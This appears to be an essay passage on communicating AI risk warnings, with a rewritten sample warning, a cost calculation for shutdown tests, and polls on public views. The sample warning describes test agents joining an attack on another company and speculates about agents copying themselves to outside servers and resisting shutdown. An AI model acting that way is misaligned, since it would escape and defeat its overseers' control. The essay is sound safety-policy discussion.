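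People who warn about AI risks should say in advance what it would mean if nothing happened. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 5 percent, spread evenly over the period. After two years without one, the chance for the remaining eight is still about 4 percent. Explaining this at the start would make it harder for critics to declare the warning wrong after two years. The same explanation could become an excuse for never admitting error, so the expert should also name results that would count against the warning, such as capable models repeatedly failing to escape when testers give them the chance.

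AI companies should disclose what they stand to gain from a warning, and so should campaigners and researchers who depend on grants. But disclosure can backfire. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain and colleagues found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and that their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Evidence that outsiders can check protects audiences better than disclosure does.

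People who warn about an AI risk should specify when to tighten safeguards and when to loosen them, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA. This is harder with AI because an accident severe enough to justify stricter rules might leave no chance to adopt them. Worrying test results should therefore be enough to tighten the rules. Loosening them should require more evidence of safety than a period without accidents.

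### A vague warning, rewritten

Consider a typical warning:

> AI systems are becoming dangerously powerful. We could soon lose control of them, and the world must act before it is too late.

The warning has no mechanism, probability or date, and does not say who should act. People who believe it can do little except worry or oppose AI altogether. An imaginary organisation that tests AI systems might write this instead, with figures invented for the example:

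> AI companies let large numbers of agents work on their computers. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on another company. We think more capable agents might copy themselves to outside servers and resist attempts to stop them, though this last step is conjecture. We put the chance of an escape that does serious damage by the end of 2028 at 3 to 15 percent. This range is our judgement, not a measurement. We would raise it if agents in tests got around a shutdown system, and lower it if they kept failing when testers made escape easy. We ask the six leading companies to install independent shutdown systems and let outsiders test them every three months, which would cost each company about $10 million a year. We earn money from such tests, so we will publish our methods for others to check. Two years without such an escape would not prove us wrong, because the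 shutdown systems may have worked or the companies may have been lucky. The test records will be better evidence. If agents never come close to defeating a shutdown system, yearly tests will be enough. If a system fails, the company should stop running agents until it has fixed the fault. There is a smaller chance that nobody could stop such agents, and our proposal would not be enough to prevent that.

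Readers can compare the cost of this request with the losses it could prevent. Six companies would spend a total of $120 million over two years. If a serious escape would cost $10 billion and the shutdown systems halved the chance of one, they would save $150 million on average even at the lowest estimate of 3 percent (0.03 × $10 billion × 0.5). The systems would pay for themselves at any probability above 2.4 percent, so people who put the chance at 3 percent and people who put it at 15 percent could both support the request.

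The new version is much longer, and journalists may quote only one sentence. The organisation should therefore write that sentence itself and include the request, for example: "Escaped AI agents could do serious damage, so companies should prove that they can shut them down." The sentence should keep the word "could", because the summary of the 1975 reactor study caused a lot of trouble by leaving out the uncertainty.

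### Does a modest request hide an extreme danger?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To people who share the view in its title, asking for shutdown tests seems almost dishonest. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent and a safeguard cuts it by a tenth, to 45 percent. The safeguard is easily worth adopting, but people who hear only this modest request may reasonably assume that the danger is modest too.

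The history of CFCs gives this argument some support, because public interest faded once Americans had replaced CFC sprays, which was the easy part. Hatz's review also describes how the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. These proposals failed, but governments were able to consider them only because people had made them.

A blunt warning can change minds in the right setting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard book event. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. The median estimate after the event was 70 percent. The participants had chosen to attend, one of the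 researchers was promoting his own book, and nobody measured whether the new opinions lasted or led to action.

Blunt warnings have a drawback if they make disaster sound inevitable. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that treating the future as fixed narrows the choice of policies. They compare a text by Soares's institute with an optimistic manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement by critics of AI's present harms. The criticism is only partly fair to the institute, which proposes an internationally coordinated halt or strict limits to avoid disaster.

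A communicator can state the full danger and still ask for a modest first step, if they say plainly that the step is not enough. The last paragraph of the rewritten warning does this. People who believe that only a worldwide halt would be adequate should say so, because hiding that belief would mislead the public and damage trust if it came out later. They also need to explain how rivals could verify the halt and what evidence would allow work to resume.

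### Does talk of catastrophe invite overreaction?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial took the opposite position, stating that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and considers how little evidence should be enough to take an extreme risk seriously. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute tested its advice on 8,255 American adults, according to its *Methods Supplement*, but its main goals were to reduce bias and help marginalised communities, not to prevent a catastrophe.

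Past overreactions, such as Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima, give the editors' concern some weight. Frightened people who see no safeguard they can support may reject AI altogether and lose its benefits in medicine and elsewhere. But people can't prepare for a catastrophe that no one mentions, and the experiments on AI messages have not shown that a warning by itself makes most people want a ban.

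A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters suggests that support for an AI policy depends heavily on the alternatives people are given. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 66 percent preferred oversight when the alternative was a ban on more powerful AI, which 21 percent chose. When the only options were an outright ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety, and support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how it asked the question. Still, the share choosing a ban differed by 42 points between the two questions, and the Cambridge decision on recombinant DNA also suggests that the alternatives matter.
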